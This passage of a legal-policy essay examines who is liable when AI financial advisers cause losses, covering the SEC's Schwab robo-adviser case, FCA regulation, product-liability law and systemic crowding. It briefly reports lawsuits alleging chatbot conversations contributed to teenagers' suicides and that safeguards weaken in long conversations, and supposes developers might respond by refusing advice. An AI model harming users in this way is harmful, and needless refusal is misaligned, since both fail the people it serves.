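A licensed firm that offers an AI adviser can't avoid its duties by blaming the company that built the model. The FCA holds firms responsible for third-party AI services, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). A claimant faces a harder problem when an automated service applies one questionable choice to every account, because each portfolio can still look reasonable.

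The brokerage Charles Schwab launched a robo-adviser with no advisory fee in 2015. It kept a fixed percentage of each account in cash, ranging from 6% to 29.4% across portfolios, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab deposited that cash with its own bank, which lent the money out at a higher rate than it paid the clients. Schwab had made almost $46 million from the difference by 2018, JD Supra reports.

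A reviewer would probably approve a single client's portfolio with 10% in cash, since many sensible investors hold that much. If the cash earned 3 percentage points less than the investments it replaced, a client with $100,000 would lose $300 a year. Few people would sue over that, but a million such clients would together lose $300 million a year.

The SEC's case depended on the difference between what Schwab told its clients and what it knew, so the SEC did not have to show that any client's portfolio was unsuitable. Schwab's subsidiaries had told clients that a disciplined method for building portfolios determined the amount of cash in them. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) says that the firms' own analyses showed the cash allocations would be less profitable for clients under most market conditions, and that the firms failed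 to disclose this. Schwab agreed to pay $187 million, including a $135 million penalty, and the money was to go to investors. LexBlog notes that Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Clients who sued over the same product did worse. Six days before the SEC's order, a federal court in California dismissed a class action alleging that the robo-adviser breached Schwab's fiduciary duty, according to ThinkAdvisor (2022). The comparison is limited because a settlement is not a ruling, and a dismissal does not necessarily mean that the portfolios were good for clients. But Schwab paid to settle a claim of misleading disclosure, and showing that each portfolio was sound would not have rebutted that claim.

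The same theory could apply to a language-model adviser. If a company advertised that its model considered a client's whole financial position, while its own tests showed that the model ignored linked debts, the SEC or a client could argue that the company had misled people. A regulator could prove this from the company's documents without reconstructing every client's losses. But a company could avoid this kind of liability by disclosing the weakness without fixing it.

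### General-purpose chatbots

If Helen used a general-purpose chatbot in Britain, the FCA's suitability rules would probably not apply, and she could not take her complaint to the ombudsman. Mills (2026) explains in *The Mills Review*, an FCA-commissioned study of AI and consumer finance, that British regulation depends on the activity a company carries out, so a general-purpose tool can influence people's financial decisions without clear oversight. About 26% of consumers trust such tools for financial advice. Mills recommends that the FCA "secure and adapt" the boundary of regulation, and warns that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change and firms depend on outside suppliers.

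The FCA responded in an October 2026 speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. She said that the FCA was including six of the review's seven recommendations in its current work, EconoTimes reports. She asked providers of general-purpose tools for clear and consistent disclaimers but set no deadline. She also said that the FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear, according to Professional Adviser (2026).

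Many users misunderstand that boundary. In July, the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, 32% expected compensation from the ombudsman or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme if AI advice went wrong. Since 73% knew that AI could be inaccurate, some may accept the risk of a bad answer partly because they expect compensation.

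Clearer disclaimers would correct that belief, but they could make it harder for clients to win in court. To succeed in a negligence claim over the advice, Helen would generally have to show that the company took responsibility for it and that she reasonably relied on it. A prominent statement that the chatbot does not give financial advice makes both harder to prove. She may have a better argument if she paid for the chatbot. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to provide a service with reasonable care and skill, and the business cannot exclude that duty in its terms. She would still have to persuade a court that answering her questions counted as a service under the Act, and that reasonable care included asking about her debts.

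The defence that every answer was sound is probably strongest here, because the company can say that it only promised to answer questions. Fatchett, a solicitor, tested the FCA's position by asking several widely available models for financial advice. If courts or regulators decided that the answers were regulated advice, the company would need permission to give them, and it would no longer be enough to say that it had only answered the question.

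American law is also unclear about whether a chatbot counts as an investment adviser. It broadly defines an adviser as someone paid for advice about securities, with an exception for publications, such as newsletters, whose advice is not personal. A chatbot linked to a client's accounts looks less like a newsletter, although its owner could argue that users pay for a general tool and not for advice. In 2023, the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to remove or neutralise conflicts of interest in their predictive software, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would not have helped Helen anyway, because it would have covered only licensed firms and only conflicts of interest.

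### The developer

A developer that doesn't deal with clients has no duty to give them suitable advice. The more promising claim against the developer is that the model is a defective product. This claim fits a series of recommendations well because a court can ask whether the design is dangerous without having to find one bad answer. A model that stores a client's name but not its own earlier advice to empty her savings account might be defective even if each of its answers passes review.

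The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes such claims easier. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

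But the directive compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so Helen could not use it to recover her investment losses, however defective the model was. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to help people bring fault-based claims for harm from AI, but dropped it in 2025.

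Two American lawsuits have sought to hold chatbot companies liable for suicides that followed months of conversation. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The case later settled. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, another teenager's parents allege that ChatGPT's design contributed to his suicide. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

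Claims like these treat the conversations as a whole, so a developer can't answer them just by showing that most of the messages were harmless. But they concern deaths, and in most American states product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses like Helen's. She would have to rely on a contract, a misleading statement or a professional duty, and there may be none if the developer never dealt with her.

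### The client

British law also requires the FCA to take into account the principle that clients have some responsibility for their decisions. In a negligence claim, a court can reduce the compensation if the client's carelessness contributed to the loss. If the court found Helen a quarter responsible for a loss of £60,000, she would receive £45,000. The company would have to show what a sensible person in her position would have done differently.

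The defence that every recommendation was sound works against the company here. If a trained reviewer could read each answer and find nothing wrong, it is hard to blame Helen, who had never taken out an investment loan, for missing the problem. The company can't easily argue that the danger was too hidden for its experts to see but obvious to her.

It would still be fair to reduce her compensation if she concealed other debts when the chatbot asked about them, or if she ignored a warning not to borrow without six months' savings. There is less reason to reduce it if the chatbot never asked, because she may not have known that the loan was relevant to a question about shares. Dunne told Fenech that clients are responsible for reading documents before they sign them and for pointing out mistakes. That is reasonable when the mistake is a wrong date of birth, but less so when it is an assumption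 about charges that a client has no reason to question.

Both sides could cite the survey of younger investors. A company could argue that most people know not to rely on AI blindly, since 86% of respondents understood the need to check the sources it cites. But 38% were happy to make an investment decision based solely on AI output, so a company can foresee that many clients will do so. Most people in the British trial also said they had followed the advice they received, so a company can hardly claim to be surprised when clients act on its recommendations.

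### When every firm has met its duty

Losses from correlated advice are the hardest to recover. If several firms advise their clients to sell the same fund, each firm can defend its advice, because it owed a duty only to its own clients and had no control over the other firms. A client who sued her adviser would have to show that she should have received different advice, but if everyone else was about to sell, selling early may have been best for her.

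The developer of a single dominant chatbot is a better target for a claim, because it controls the whole policy and could have predicted the crowding. The client would still have to show that the developer had a duty to protect her from other users' trades, and prove what the price would have been without those trades. Regulators have therefore concentrated on preventing such losses instead of deciding who should pay for them.

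Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. They warn that uncertainty about liability for AI advice is itself a risk to that system. They also note that existing rules understandably focus on protecting individuals and may not do enough about systemic risk.

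One group of proposals aims to help markets absorb sudden selling. It includes changing how much capital and easily sold assets financial institutions must hold, and improving circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall. In the earlier example, a fund's price ended at 81 after 70% of its clients sold. If the fund had kept enough cash to pay the first tenth of its clients without selling bonds, the price would have ended at 83.

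That is a small improvement, and holding cash lowers returns in ordinary years, as Schwab's clients found. A trading pause gives people time to think, but many would spend it asking the same chatbot what to do, and anyone who needed money urgently would have to wait. Capital requirements apply to financial institutions and would not normally cover a chatbot's developer or its users.

Cecchetti and colleagues also propose labels to show customers when a financial product uses AI. These could help a client avoid such products, but a label on a fund would not reveal that a chatbot had recommended it, or how many other people were getting the same advice. The client would need to know that number, and only the developer or a supervisor could tell her.

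The proposal most relevant to liability is that AI providers and users should have "skin in the game", meaning that they bear an appropriate share of the risk. Suppose crowding costs clients £9 million on top of what the bad news cost them, and the developer has to pay a tenth of it. The developer would save £900,000 by preventing the crowding, perhaps by advising clients to sell at different points. But calculating the £9 million would require an estimate of what the price would have been without the crowding. Developers might also respond by refusing to advise people, or by giving everyone the same cautious answer, which could create a new crowd. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that all their proposals need further analysis.

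Mills recommends better supervision across the whole system. The FCA would use AI tools to look for patterns that no single firm can see, and would monitor the models and infrastructure that firms share. This fits the problem better than reviewing clients' files separately, but it would work less well for general-purpose chatbots unless their developers also had to share records of the chatbots' advice. Those records would be sensitive. A supervisor whose tools relied on the same few models might also miss what those models missed.

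Mills also recommends a trusted public-interest AI service to improve people's financial skills. It could help people who can't afford an adviser, but if millions used it, it would be another shared policy. A supervisor could at least inspect that policy before people relied on it.

A firm that varies its advice must still respect its duty to each client. If it sent half its clients to a worse fund to avoid crowding, it would harm them for the benefit of others, and they could reasonably sue. When several choices are equally suitable, the firm can avoid this conflict by spreading clients across similar funds or setting different dates for them to rebalance. But an adviser whose only duty is to the individual client currently has little legal reason to do so.
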